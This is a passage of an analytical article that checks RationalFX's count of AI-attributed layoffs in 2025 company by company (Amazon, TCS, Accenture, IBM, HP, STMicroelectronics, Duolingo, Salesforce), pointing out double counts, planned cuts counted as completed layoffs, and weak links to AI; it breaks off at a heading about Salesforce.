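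If "AI-related" means that AI was the main cause, the case against applying the label to Amazon's cut is stronger than the case for it. If it means only that someone has linked the cut to AI, Amazon belongs on the list, because Galetti made the link herself. RationalFX went further, writing that Amazon had given AI as "the reason", and Mzekandaba repeated that claim as fact.

RationalFX could have taken Jassy's remarks into account in every version but the first. Business Today published the firm's October numbers, which already included Amazon's 14,000 cuts in the AI count, a few hours before he spoke on the earnings call. RationalFX made the same attribution in January, more than two months after his remarks, without mentioning them. If Amazon's cuts were not attributed to AI, the AI count for 2025 would be 55,840, or 22.8% of total layoffs instead of 28.5%.

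### From 14,000 to 19,555

RationalFX counts 19,555 Amazon layoffs in 2025, 5,555 more than the October cut. Its earlier releases show where most of the difference came from.

| Release | Amazon entry | What RationalFX listed |
|---|---:|---|
| September | 3,350 | About 1,900 at warehouses in Quebec, 200 in the fashion and fitness group, and about 1,250 others |
| 1 October | 3,500 | 150 delivery drivers in Queens, New York |
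| 21 October | 5,555 | 555 in Los Angeles and Orange counties, and 1,500 in human resources |
| 30 October | 19,555 | 14,000 corporate jobs |

California EDD's *WARN report for 7/1/25 to 6/30/26*, the state's official list of notices, lists four Amazon closures affecting 149, 107, 126 and 173 employees, which add up to the 555. The sites were Amazon Fresh supermarkets, as CNBC's *Amazon shutters 4 Fresh stores in Southern California* (2025) reported. Most people would not call a supermarket closure a technology layoff. The closures also took effect on 6 January 2026, just after the year RationalFX was counting.

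The 1,500 in human resources are more doubtful. Del Rey had reported a plan to cut up to 15% of a department with more than 10,000 employees. In its 21 October release in ITEdgeNews, RationalFX seems to have counted the maximum, 15% of 10,000, as a completed layoff. By 30 October it had also added all 14,000 corporate cuts, although LeadDev and Smolyn list human resources among the departments affected by that round. Amazon had also recorded severance costs for planned cuts in the quarter that ended on 30 September, which suggests the whole round was already planned when Del Rey's article appeared. RationalFX therefore probably counted these people twice, and 18,055 would be a better number for the entry.

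Some of the 14,000 also kept their jobs into 2026. Galetti offered most employees 90 days to look for another role inside Amazon, and some presumably found one. Counted from her memo, the 90 days ended on 26 January. In Luxembourg, where European law required negotiations first, Amazon lowered its planned cut from 470 people to 370 and expected to notify most of them in February. But Galetti described the 14,000 as an overall reduction after hiring in some areas, so more than 14,000 people may have lost their roles.

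The Luxembourg cut may also explain why RationalFX's January release gives two numbers for Microsoft, 19,215 and 20,009. The higher number equals Amazon's entry plus two additions from December, 370 jobs in Luxembourg and 84 in Washington State. RationalFX wrote in its 1 October release, in ITEdgeNews, that Intel and Microsoft led the United States with 33,900 and 19,215 layoffs. The January release has the same sentence with 20,009 as the second number. Someone seems to have updated the number when Amazon overtook Microsoft but left Microsoft's name.

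If so, RationalFX counted just over 20,000 job cuts at Amazon, and that total would include another double count, because Bloomberg described the Luxembourg cut as part of the 14,000. Only the 84 job cuts in Washington were new, since Amazon told GeekWire that they were unrelated to the October announcement.

Under its headquarters rule, RationalFX assigned all 19,555 Amazon layoffs to Washington State. The Seattle television station KIRO 7 reported in *Amazon lays off 84 employees in Seattle, Bellevue* (2025) that Amazon had laid off nearly 2,400 employees in the state in 2025, about an eighth of that number.

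## Tata Consultancy Services and Accenture: cuts explained by skills

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Accenture come second and third on RationalFX's list of AI-related layoffs. Together they account for 23,000 of the 69,840 cuts it attributed to AI, about a third. Both companies build and run computer systems for other businesses, and both said they were dismissing people whose skills no longer fitted the work. The 12,000 for TCS is the number of jobs it said in July 2025 that it planned to cut, while the 11,000 for Accenture is the net fall in its headcount over one quarter.

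### The TCS plan

TCS is India's largest IT services company. On 27 July 2025 it announced that it would cut about 2% of its staff during its April 2025 to March 2026 financial year. Reuters (2025) put this at roughly 12,200 jobs out of more than 613,000. Chief executive K. Krithivasan said the cut would fall mainly on "middle and senior levels", as quoted in Business Today's *TCS to cut 2% workforce by FY26* (2025). Business Today (2025) reported the next day that some junior employees would go too, particularly those who had spent a long time on the bench, the industry's term for staff waiting between client projects. *TCS headcount down by 19,755 in Sep qtr* (Das, 2025) reports that TCS had made only one other major layoff, in 2012, when it dismissed around 2,500 people for underperformance.

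Krithivasan told the Indian news site Moneycontrol, in remarks that Reuters quoted, that the cuts were "not because of AI giving some 20% productivity gains." He blamed a "skill mismatch" and cases where TCS could not find someone a new assignment, and added, "It is not because that we need less people." TCS had already trained more than 550,000 employees, about nine in ten of its staff, in basic AI skills, so a lack of such training probably doesn't explain the mismatch.

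Elsewhere in the announcement, TCS described the cut as part of a strategy that included deploying AI at scale, entering new markets and changing the make-up of its workforce. Business Today wrote in its first headline that the company "cites AI disruption and skill mismatch". The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that monitors harm caused by AI, classed the layoffs as an AI incident in *TCS Layoffs Signal AI-Driven Job Losses in India's Outsourcing Sector* (2025). It relied on press coverage linking them to automation, not on evidence from inside TCS.

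In its summer report, published by Electronics Media, RationalFX wrote that according to Krithivasan the cut was "not just a result of AI implementation". This implies that AI was one of the causes, whereas Krithivasan had said that AI productivity gains were not the reason. By January, in the release that African Eye Report published, RationalFX had linked all 12,000 cuts to "AI implementation and organisational restructuring". It didn't mention his denial or explain the change.

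Krithivasan had commercial reasons to play down AI. TCS earns its money from work that AI might make cheaper, and analysts were already asking him whether this was happening. His denial doesn't settle the question, but RationalFX offered no evidence that outweighs it. Without TCS, the AI count would be 57,840, or 23.6% of RationalFX's total layoffs.

### Planned cuts and the fall in headcount

Lane's release of 29 July shows that RationalFX added all 12,000 cuts to its count within two days of the announcement. TCS carried out the plan more slowly. On 9 October, in TCS's *Earnings Conference Call* (2025), human resources chief Sudeep Kunnumal said the company had released 1% of its workforce because of a "skill and capability mismatch". *TCS headcount falls by nearly 20,000 in Q2 FY26* (Jaswal, 2025) put this at about 6,000 people. Kunnumal still expected the total to reach roughly 2%, but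 he and Krithivasan said they were not pursuing a target. Some of the 12,000 cuts may therefore have come in early 2026, after the year RationalFX was counting, or not at all.

Meanwhile, TCS's headcount fell by much more than 6,000. The table combines figures from Das, Storyboard18 (an Indian business news site) and Dhruvaraj (2026), *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, whose headline misstates the article's figure of 4,258. The totals for March 2025, March 2026 and June 2026 come from adding or subtracting the reported changes.

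| End of | TCS headcount | Change in the quarter |
|---|---:|---:|
| March 2025 | 607,979 | – |
| June 2025 | 613,069 | +5,090 |
| September 2025 | 593,314 | −19,755 |
| December 2025 | 582,163 | −11,151 |
| March 2026 | 584,519 | +2,356 |
| June 2026 | 593,798 | +9,279 |
| September 2026 | 598,056 | +4,258 |

TCS's workforce shrank by 30,906 in the second half of 2025, about two and a half times the planned cut. NITES, an Indian IT workers' group, accused the company of underreporting its layoffs and forcing people to resign. According to Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations* (2025), the group argued partly that the rate at which employees left voluntarily had fallen, so the departures must have been "management-driven".

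This argument is weak because the number of dismissals can't be worked out from the net change in headcount alone. The voluntary attrition rate was 13.3% over the previous twelve months, down by half a percentage point, or only about 3,000 people a year. At that rate, roughly 20,000 employees resign in an ordinary quarter, and TCS normally hires enough people to replace them. If it hired only about 6,000 between July and September, then resignations and the 6,000 announced releases would explain the whole fall. If it hired 15,000, it must have dismissed nearly 9,000 more people than it announced.

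By TCS's own account, though, NITES was right that the company dismissed more than 6,000 people that quarter. Kunnumal told analysts that the 1% did not include "involuntary attrition" under TCS's usual rules on performance and time spent on the bench, but he did not say how many people left that way. TCS set aside 11.35 billion rupees for severance, or about 1.9 million rupees each for 6,000 people, but we can't work out the total from this because employees who left under the ordinary rules may have received less or nothing.

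Some journalists have since reported the net fall in headcount as layoffs. Das (2026), in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*, wrote that TCS had decided "to lay off nearly 20,000 people". A year earlier, he had correctly reported that headcount fell by 19,755 and that TCS planned about 12,260 layoffs.

### Accenture's 11,000

RationalFX similarly treated a net fall in Accenture's headcount as layoffs. It listed "11,000 layoffs" in its ranking, but wrote elsewhere in the same release that the company had "reduced its workforce by approximately 11,000 positions". Only the second description is accurate, because Accenture's results for the quarters that ended in May and August 2025 show a net fall in worldwide headcount close to that number.

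Accenture was dismissing people in that quarter. Chief executive Julie Sweet told analysts on 25 September that retraining was the company's main strategy, but that it was also "exiting on a compressed timeline" people for whom retraining was "not a viable path for the skills we need" (Accenture, *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2025). Accenture was also looking for savings in its own operations, partly through AI. Neither Sweet nor finance chief Angie Park said how many people it was dismissing.

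The restructuring charge doesn't show how many jobs were cut either. Accenture recorded $615 million in the quarter to the end of August and expected about $250 million more in the next. These sums covered both severance and the sale of two acquired businesses, and Park did not separate the two costs. Fortune (2026) later reported a total of $923 million. RationalFX's entry covers only the first half of the six-month programme and includes unrelated resignations.

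Park also said on the call that headcount would rise in the new financial year in all three of Accenture's regional markets, including the United States and Europe. When an analyst asked by how much, she did not give a number. The company expected to save more than $1 billion from the programme and planned to reinvest the money in its staff and business.

Accenture's revenue had grown by 7% over the year, and its employees were spending about 93% of their available time on client projects, a rate that one analyst on the call described as a record. Sweet attributed the high rate to demand and said AI had not changed it structurally.

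The link between AI and these dismissals is still stronger than at TCS. Sweet presented the staff strategy as part of preparing Accenture for AI, and said the number of AI and data specialists had grown from 40,000 to 77,000 in two years. Fortune (2025) called the programme an "AI-related reorg". But when an analyst asked how it related to Accenture's own use of AI, Sweet answered that the moves were "primarily due to our talent strategy". She was describing an effort to employ more people with AI skills, rather than to replace consultants with software. Accenture also sells advice on adopting AI, so it had an interest in presenting the dismissals as part of its own transformation.

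The AI list therefore combines two methods. RationalFX used the announced figure of 12,000 for TCS, but for Accenture, which never announced a figure, it added up the declines in the quarters when headcount fell. The same calculation for TCS would have given 30,906 and put the company first on the list, well ahead of Amazon.

### Skills mismatch and replacement

A skills mismatch exists when a company's employees can't do the work it needs done. Suppose an IT company employs 100 software testers, and its clients want fewer tests and more help with cloud computing. The company retrains 70 of the testers, dismisses the other 30 and hires 30 cloud engineers. Headcount is unchanged, and software has not replaced the dismissed testers. If the company instead bought an AI program that did the testing, it could dismiss all 100 testers and hire nobody, and AI would have replaced them.

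AI can cause a skills mismatch even when it can't do the worker's job. If clients start asking for AI projects, a specialist in older systems may have nothing to do. Laying off that specialist would be closest to a cut after AI disruption, since AI has changed what customers want to buy. But other technologies have had the same effect. Sweet compared AI with earlier shifts, including the one from companies' own servers to the cloud, which also required Accenture to retrain its staff.

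A company's hiring helps show whether it cut jobs because of a skills mismatch or because AI replaced workers. A company with a mismatch should be recruiting people with the skills it lacks, while one that has replaced workers should have less need to. This evidence is less clear when the new recruits are paid much less than the people who left, because the company may be using "mismatch" as a polite term for cutting costs. Outsiders also have to rely on the employer's judgement about who could have been retrained.

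There are signs that TCS wanted to cut costs. Kunnumal said the company was releasing mid-level and senior people who were "not able to find the right role based on their seniority", which suggests a shortage of senior roles as much as a lack of technical knowledge. Indian IT companies try to keep a pyramid of many junior employees under a few senior ones, because they can charge clients for junior staff while paying them far less than senior staff. TCS's finance chief, Samir Seksaria, reported that "rebalancing of pyramid" had added 0.4 percentage points to the operating margin that quarter.

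Pay rises and higher quarterly bonuses had cost TCS 0.7 points over the same period, so changing the pyramid recovered more than half of that. The company had told CRN in August that about 80% of its employees would get a rise. TCS seems to have been spending less on its upper levels while trying to keep most of its other staff, since a company that was simply short of money would probably have held pay down.

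### How AI can reduce demand for outsourced work

Outsourcing companies have traditionally charged for the number of people they assign and the hours those people work. Suppose a client pays for 100 engineers, and AI tools reduce the work its project needs by 20%. The client can insist on paying for only 80. The other 20 go to the bench while the company tries to place them on other projects. If it can't, it may eventually dismiss 20 people, though not necessarily the same 20. One might be a manager from another team whose own tasks AI can't do. AI has reduced the company's need for staff, but nobody can identify a particular worker whom a program replaced.

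Whether this leads to fewer jobs depends on how much new work the company finds. If AI saves a share *s* of the effort on each project, the amount of work has to grow enough to make up for it:

*growth in work needed to keep the same staff = s / (1 − s)*

With a saving of 20%, a company needs 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, more work to keep the same number of engineers. On the October call, TCS's chief operating officer, Aarthi Subramanian, said that productivity gains in software engineering began at around 10% to 15% and would move towards 20% to 25%. TCS would therefore need 11% to 18% more engineering work at first, and later 25% to 33% more. Its international revenue had grown by only about 0.7% in the previous financial year. The comparison is rough, because the gains apply to only part of TCS's work and were just starting to appear.

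Subramanian's upper range includes the 20% gain that Krithivasan had ruled out as the reason for the cuts in July. Both statements can be true if the gains were still too small to matter in the summer of 2025, but the statements together make it harder to believe that AI would stay irrelevant to TCS's staffing for long.

An analyst on the same call suggested that the effect might be modest. He argued that AI mainly helps with writing new software, while TCS earns most of its money from maintaining existing systems, and that companies had already automated most of the simplest support work. Subramanian replied that maintenance and support were also becoming "AI led" and that the first savings were appearing there.

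The way clients pay may strengthen the effect. Subramanian expected the industry to move from charging for effort to charging for outcomes, such as a finished system at an agreed price. An outsourcing company that charges for effort earns less when it uses fewer people. Charging for outcomes gives it a stronger reason to cut staff, because it keeps the savings on wages, at least until clients negotiate lower prices.

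Sweet rejected the idea that AI would shrink the market. She told analysts that clients put their savings into the next projects on their lists, which she called "virtually unlimited". Accenture's 2025 results support her view. Revenue from managed services, in which it runs clients' systems and operations, grew by 9%, compared with 5% for consulting. If AI were already taking away outsourced work on a large scale, managed services should have been among the first parts of the business to weaken.

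The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. *Accenture postQ* (Jain and Khandelwal, 2026) reported that Accenture's new contracts in the quarter to the end of May were weaker than analysts had expected, particularly in managed services. In October the company forecast mid-single-digit growth for the next two years and said that AI services were helping to offset pressure on revenue, according to Business Standard's *Accenture bets on AI, targets mid-single-digit growth for next two years* (2026). Some of that pressure may have had causes other than AI, since Accenture had also lost work from the US federal government, and in 2025 Krithivasan had blamed economic uncertainty for clients' tight budgets.

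TCS's competitors Infosys, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra sell similar services to similar clients, but The Daily Brief, a newsletter from the Indian stockbroker Zerodha, pointed out that none of them made cuts on the scale of TCS's. This suggests that the layoffs had more to do with how TCS was organised than with a fall in demand across the industry. But it doesn't rule out such a fall, because at a resignation rate of 13%, an Indian IT company can shrink quickly without layoffs by hiring less.

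### Headcount in late 2026

TCS employed 598,056 people at the end of September 2026, after three quarters of growth. It had regained about half the jobs it lost in the second half of 2025, but still had 15,013 fewer employees than in June 2025. Recent graduates made up much of the intake. Dhruvaraj reported that about 24,000 joined in six months, compared with a net increase of 13,537 employees. TCS was also using more subcontractors and hiring ahead of demand for newer skills.

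This pattern fits Krithivasan's explanation better than it fits replacement by AI. TCS dismissed mid-level and senior employees and then hired tens of thousands of others, so it still needed people. The pattern is also consistent with cost cutting, since graduates earn less.

The recovery also does not rule out an effect from AI. TCS's revenue for the quarter was 11% higher than a year earlier, with only 0.8% more staff. Some of that gap may come from exchange rates, because TCS earns most of its revenue abroad and reports it in rupees. In the same quarter of 2025, its revenue rose 3.7% from the previous quarter in rupees but only 0.8% at constant exchange rates.

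Accenture also appears to have grown. Morningstar's *Accenture PLC*, an undated company profile, lists 814,000 employees, though it also gives the total as "around 800,000". The profile lists August 2027 as the end of the current financial year, so the number probably dates from autumn 2026. If it is right, Accenture has added about 35,000 people since August 2025, three times the number of layoffs RationalFX counted there.

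Sweet nevertheless said in October 2026 that AI was letting the company do more with fewer new hires. *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026) reported that revenue per employee had risen and that Accenture planned to keep adding staff in 2027, including at entry level, but more slowly. The available numbers support the claim about revenue per employee. Annual revenue rose by 6.5% to $74.2 billion, while Morningstar's figure implies that headcount rose by about 4.5%, so revenue per employee rose by roughly 2%.

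Hiring also slowed elsewhere in the Indian industry. The five largest IT companies added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Das. The whole increase came from TCS, which lost 14,665 people in the 2025 period and gained 13,537 in the 2026 one. The other four companies together added about 2,500 people, down from about 17,800.

Das reported that AI was reducing demand for routine roles while creating openings in AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity. He also quoted Gaurav Vasu, head of the research firm UnearthInsights, who thought client demand was still weak. Both could explain why the four companies hired so few people. RationalFX's count would not include this slowdown, because a job that is never filled isn't a layoff.

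## IBM, HP and Duolingo: three numbers that need checking

IBM, HP and Duolingo account for 17,000 of the layoffs RationalFX attributed to AI, about a quarter of that count. The 9,000 for IBM matches an estimate from unnamed sources that IBM does not appear to have confirmed. The 6,000 for HP is the upper end of a plan for job cuts that runs until October 2028. The 2,000 for Duolingo, a language-learning app company, is more than twice its workforce, and its chief executive says it has never laid off a full-time employee.

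### IBM: an estimate from unnamed sources

RationalFX's January release does not give a source for the IBM entry, but the same number appeared in the press in March 2025. The Register, a British technology news site, reported that month that IBM was laying off staff across the United States, including about a quarter of its Cloud Classic unit. A source told the site that the layoffs numbered "in the thousands" and that IBM was keeping the exact figure private, according to Slashdot's *IBM Cuts Thousands of Jobs, Cloud Classic Unit Hit Hard*.

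Verdict, citing The Register's sources, wrote that IBM would cut around 9,000 US jobs in 2025, but added that exact figures were undisclosed. People Matters' *IBM quietly cuts thousands of employees* attributed the number to insiders, who thought the layoffs "could impact around 9,000 workers". The 9,000 figure was therefore a March estimate of how many people IBM might dismiss.

Some layoffs did take place. CRN's *IBM Cuts From Roles In Neudesic, Cloud Classic Operations* (2025) reported that former employees had confirmed their job losses on LinkedIn. But IBM had not issued an official statement when The American Bazaar covered the story.

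IBM did confirm a later round of cuts in November, when a spokesperson said it would affect "a low single-digit percentage" of the company's global workforce that quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *IBM to Cut Thousands of Roles in Focus on Software Growth* (2025). IBTimes UK's *IBM Massive Layoff* put that workforce at about 270,000 at the end of 2024, so a cut of 1% to 3% would be about 2,700 to 8,100 people.

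RationalFX's figure of 9,000 for IBM probably doesn't include the November round. Its AI count rose by about 20,000 after 1 October, and the new entries for Amazon and HP account for all of that rise. Adding 9,000 for IBM in November would have made the rise about 29,000, unless RationalFX also removed other entries of similar size. The 9,000 was therefore almost certainly in the count by 1 October, a month before IBM gave even an approximate size for a cut.

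The entry could therefore be too low as well as too high. If IBM dismissed 9,000 people after the March report and another 3% of its staff in November, the total would be about 17,000. If "thousands" in March meant only two or three thousand, and the November round was 1%, the total would be closer to 5,000. The rounds may also overlap, because Verdict described the 9,000 as cuts for all of 2025.

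IEEE ComSoc published an even higher number for IBM, "~17,000 to 19,700", without a source. The rest of its list mostly matches RationalFX's. IEEE ComSoc may have added the March estimate to a cut of 3% or 4% in November, which would give 17,100 to 19,800. CRN left IBM out of its ten largest technology layoffs of 2025, although 9,000 layoffs would have put it sixth.

The AI label has less support than the number. The Register's sources said that IBM was moving work to India, and Tom's Hardware's *IBM cuts thousands in Cloud Classic, other units* noted that the company had far more open positions there than in the United States. A job moved from Texas to India is still done by a person. Bloomberg gave another reason for the November round, a shift towards faster-growing software and services.

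In 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said he could "easily see" AI and automation replacing 30% of non-customer-facing positions, such as office jobs in human resources, over five years, Hypertext reported. But this was a forecast, and the March layoffs also affected consulting and sales, where many employees deal with customers.

In its year-end list, CRN named IBM among the companies that had cited AI's ability to take over work as a reason for layoffs, but it did not quote IBM or say how many jobs were involved. AI may well have replaced some of IBM's office staff in 2025, but that would not justify attributing all 9,000 layoffs to AI.

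### HP: three years of cuts counted in one

HP's number comes from the company's announcement on 25 November 2025 that it expected to reduce its "gross global headcount by approximately 4,000-6,000 employees" by the end of fiscal 2028 (HP, 2025). Its fiscal year ends on 31 October, so HP had almost three years to make the cuts. "Gross" means that the range doesn't subtract new hires, so headcount could fall by less.

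RationalFX had added the full 6,000 to its 2025 count by the next day. Only 36 days of the year remained, and HP's announcement did not say how many people would leave in that time. There are two ways to make a rough estimate:

- **By time:** the plan runs for 1,071 days from the announcement, and 36 days is 3.4% of that. If HP made the cuts at a steady rate, about 130 to 200 people would have left in 2025.
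- **By cost:** HP expected the plan to cost about $650 million, including $250 million, or 38%, in fiscal 2026. If job cuts followed the same schedule, 1,500 to 2,300 people would leave in that fiscal year, and about 160 to 240 of them before the end of December.

Both methods give an estimate of about 200 departures, or 3% of RationalFX's entry, but neither is precise. The $650 million includes costs other than severance, and companies can record severance before anyone leaves. HP may have dismissed anywhere from nobody to several hundred people under the plan in 2025, but it would have had to move far faster than its own timetable to dismiss 6,000.

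RationalFX also counted 2,100 other layoffs at HP, bringing the company's total to 8,100. Most of the 2,100 probably come from a separate February plan to cut 1,000 to 2,000 jobs. Layoffs.fyi recorded that round as 2,000 layoffs, according to FOX 5 DC's *HP to slash up to 6,000 jobs by 2028*, so RationalFX seems to have used the top of a range for HP twice. CRN's 2025 ranking counted only the February plan, at "up to 2,000", and mentioned the November plan separately. On that basis, HP's full entry would be no more than about 2,300.

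The AI label fits HP better than IBM. HP said its November plan was meant to improve customer satisfaction, product innovation and productivity "through artificial intelligence adoption and enablement". Chief executive Enrique Lores said the company had started testing AI in its operations two years earlier. He had concluded that HP needed to redesign a process before AI could significantly affect it.

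His explanation suggests that HP expected AI to replace some employees. It also suggests that much of the redesign was still to come, which is another reason not to include the cuts in the 2025 total. Cost was a factor too. Finance chief Karen Parkhill said HP was acting to "mitigate recent cost headwinds", and the company's forecast included added costs from US trade rules.

### STMicroelectronics: voluntary departures in later years

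RationalFX's figure of 5,000 for the chip maker STMicroelectronics has the same timing problem, and few if any of the departures were layoffs. In April 2025, STMicroelectronics (2025) said it expected up to 2,800 people to leave voluntarily over three years, "mainly in 2026 and 2027", in addition to normal attrition.

The higher number came from chief executive Jean-Marc Chery, who in June added about 2,000 people he expected to leave through attrition. That brings the total to 4,800, close to the 5,000 that Vifflin reported for Reuters. Chery also said that talks in one country, apparently Italy, might delay the plan. In France, STMicroelectronics intended to cut about 1,000 jobs through voluntary redundancy, according to Eurofound (2025), the EU agency that tracks large restructurings.

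Attrition clearly doesn't belong in a count of layoffs. Voluntary redundancy is a borderline case, because the employer decides to cut the job but the employee agrees to go. RationalFX excluded voluntary buyouts from its May data, so it should have excluded these departures too.

In its summer report, which Electronics Media published, RationalFX wrote that it was "unclear how many will be laid off this year". It cited media estimates of 2,000 to 5,000 and then used the highest.

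The error hardly affects the worldwide total. But without STMicroelectronics, Switzerland's total would fall to 156, and the country would almost certainly drop out of RationalFX's top ten.

STMicroelectronics is not among the ten companies on RationalFX's AI list, although its figure of 5,000 would have put it sixth. The company had said it would use more AI and automation in its factories and move away from "repetitive manual tasks". RationalFX may have left it out because AI was only one part of a plan to reorganise production, whereas HP had built its plan around AI. That distinction would be reasonable, but RationalFX did not apply it to IBM.

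A tracker can reasonably count cuts when companies announce them, because companies rarely publish when each person leaves. The method works as long as the tracker calls the total announced cuts and counts each plan once. RationalFX instead described everyone in its total as already laid off. It also uses WARN notices, so it risks counting people twice in later years. When HP files a notice in 2026 or 2027 for part of the 6,000, RationalFX will have to recognise that it has already counted those people.

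### Duolingo: contractors counted as employees

Duolingo had "more than 900" employees at the end of 2025, according to its annual report for that year. A company can lay off more people than it has left at the end of the year only if it was much larger at the start. But Duolingo wrote in the report that its headcount had increased and that it expected further growth "for the foreseeable future".

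Duolingo chief executive Luis von Ahn had denied laying anyone off well before RationalFX published its AI list. "We've never laid off any full-time employees. We don't plan to," he told the New York Times in an interview quoted in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo ‘did not give enough context’* (Coacci, 2025). *Duolingo CEO* (HRD, 2025) reported that he repeated this at a business festival later in the year and said Duolingo had more employees than before it adopted its AI strategy.

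The entry probably refers to contractors. In an April 2025 memo to staff, von Ahn announced that Duolingo would become "AI-first". Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted part of the memo on his blog, in which von Ahn said that the company had already replaced a slow, manual way of creating content with one that used AI. Von Ahn also set new rules, including that the company would "gradually stop using contractors to do work that AI can handle".

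Another rule was that Duolingo would approve new positions only if a team could not automate more of its work. A longer excerpt on the discussion site RBlind includes von Ahn's assurance that the change was not about "replacing Duos with AI" ("Duos" is the company's name for its employees). After a public backlash, he wrote in May that Duolingo was still hiring "at the same speed as before" (Davis, 2025, *‘Continuing to Hire’: Duolingo’s CEO Clarifies AI Stance After Backlash*).

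Duolingo had already stopped working with about 10% of its contractors around the end of 2023, mostly by letting their contracts expire. A spokesperson said that "part of that could be attributed to AI", as quoted in Tech.co's *Duolingo Sounds AI Layoffs Alarm as Human Translators Replaced*. Those contractors would not belong in a count for 2025.

It is unclear where RationalFX got its figure of 2,000. Von Ahn's memo did not say how many contractors would lose work, and he later said that their number had always "gone up and down depending on needs". Tech Newsday's *Duolingo’s AI-First Strategy Replaces Hundreds of Contractors in Major Shift* (2025) put the number in the hundreds, but it appeared the day after the memo's date, when Duolingo had said only that the change would be gradual.

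Losing a contract can hurt as much as losing a job, especially for someone who depends on one client and gets no severance pay. That is a good reason for a count to include contractors, and Duolingo would be one of the clearest examples of AI replacing them. Von Ahn had said openly that AI would do some of their work. At the festival he said that AI let each employee produce four or five times as much content in the same time and now did most of the work on new content.

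But RationalFX described the people in its count as employees, and it does not seem to have counted contractors consistently. Coacci noted that Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, dismissed 200 employees and about 500 contractors in July 2025. RationalFX's summer report mentioned only the employees. If RationalFX had also left out Duolingo's contractors, its entry for Duolingo would have been zero.

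### How the errors change the AI count

The next table shows the effect of correcting these entries. It uses the estimate of 200 for HP's November plan and assumes that STMicroelectronics and Duolingo laid off no employees in 2025. It leaves IBM's 9,000 in the total because there is no better number.

| Calculation | AI count | All layoffs | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RationalFX's published numbers | 69,840 | 244,851 | 28.5% |
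| HP, STMicroelectronics and Duolingo corrected | 62,040 | 232,051 | 26.7% |
| The same, with IBM's cuts not attributed to AI | 53,040 | 232,051 | 22.9% |

Correcting the HP and Duolingo figures removes 7,800 layoffs from the AI count, or 11%. Correcting IBM's figure makes a larger difference than the other two together, but whether to do so depends on a judgement about what caused the layoffs. Someone who thinks AI was behind the move to India could still attribute them to AI, although the reports on the March layoffs give little reason to.

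If RationalFX kept counting cuts by announcement date, HP's plan would stay in the 2025 total and should be listed as a range of 4,000 to 6,000. Using the lower end would reduce the AI count by 2,000. Duolingo's count would still be zero, because it announced no layoffs.

Other errors make the total too low. RationalFX seems to have left out IBM's November round, which could add between 2,700 and 8,100 to the worldwide total, less any overlap with the March estimate. Including contractors throughout the industry would also raise the total, but nobody has published enough data to say by how much.

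A strict count of departures in 2025 would also include people who left that year under older plans. HP, for example, already had a restructuring plan from fiscal 2023 that included workforce reductions. The correction of 5,800 for HP's November plan is therefore not a full estimate of the difference between its 2025 layoffs and RationalFX's number.

RationalFX had time to check the Duolingo and HP entries before it published its AI list in late January 2026, because von Ahn's denial had been public for five months and HP's timetable for two. The release in African Eye Report nevertheless lists both companies, along with IBM, under "layoffs due to AI implementation in 2025", without a range for HP or a note about Duolingo's contractors. It is unclear whether RationalFX has since corrected any of the three entries.

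## Salesforce, Workday, OpenText and Autodesk: cuts at software companies

Salesforce, Workday, OpenText and Autodesk account for 8,700, or about an eighth, of the layoffs RationalFX attributed to AI. Executives at Salesforce and OpenText said that AI was taking over work their employees had done. The chief executives of Workday and Autodesk wrote about investing in AI and reorganising their companies, but did not claim that AI could do the jobs they were cutting. Of the companies on the list, Salesforce made the clearest claim that AI had replaced workers. However, it says its support team shrank through attrition and transfers, so it may have laid off far fewer than the 4,000 people RationalFX counted.

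### Salesforce: from 9,000 support staff to 5,000

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. Its products include Agentforce, a platform for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to answer questions and carry out tasks. The company started using Agentforce on its own help site in early 2025.

Chief executive Marc Benioff said on a podcast at the end of August that he had reduced his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads", a fall of 44% (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). According to Benioff, AI agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations and employees had handled about the same number, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores.

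When a customer asks a question on Salesforce's help site, the language model works out what the customer wants, and the program answers using Salesforce's data. For important actions, Salesforce has the program follow fixed rules instead of letting the model decide each step. The program passes complex cases to an employee, according to ChannelNews' *Salesforce Cuts 4,000 Jobs As AI Agents Take Centre Stage*. Customer support suits this automation because many customers ask the same questions, and a person can take over when the program gets stuck.

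Benioff said that of all conversations, "50% are with agents, 50% are with humans," as quoted in VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025). In January 2026 Salesforce (2026) wrote that Agentforce had handled 2.6 million conversations in a year and was resolving 63% of customers' questions.

The agents handled 50% of conversations, and the 63% is apparently the share of those that they resolved. That would mean they resolved about 32% of all conversations, or 39% if the employees' half already included the cases that the agents had passed on.

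Both results are below the 44% fall in staff, and the agents probably resolved the easier cases, which take employees less time. AI could therefore explain much of the fall, but perhaps not all. FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, a newsletter from a venture capital firm, suggested that pressure from activist investors may also have contributed.

Benioff also said that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025 (Shein, 2025, *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*). This looks small next to a 44% fall in staff, but many of the 4,000 may have left shortly before he spoke or earned less than their colleagues, and the agents also cost money to run.

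All these numbers come from Salesforce, which sells the product it is describing. Benioff called the company "customer zero" for its AI support agents, according to IT Pro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*, so the cut also advertised Agentforce. Mitchell reported that a former employee had accused Benioff of lying and written that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime". When analysts asked Benioff about the claim on an earnings call, he said it was hard for people "to get their head around what's possible" and talked about what Agentforce could do for customers.

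Even if the numbers are right, AI did not force Salesforce to cut support staff. Mitchell noted that observers had pointed to ServiceNow, a competitor that had reportedly kept its headcount steady while AI handled 75% of its support queries.

### What happened to the 4,000

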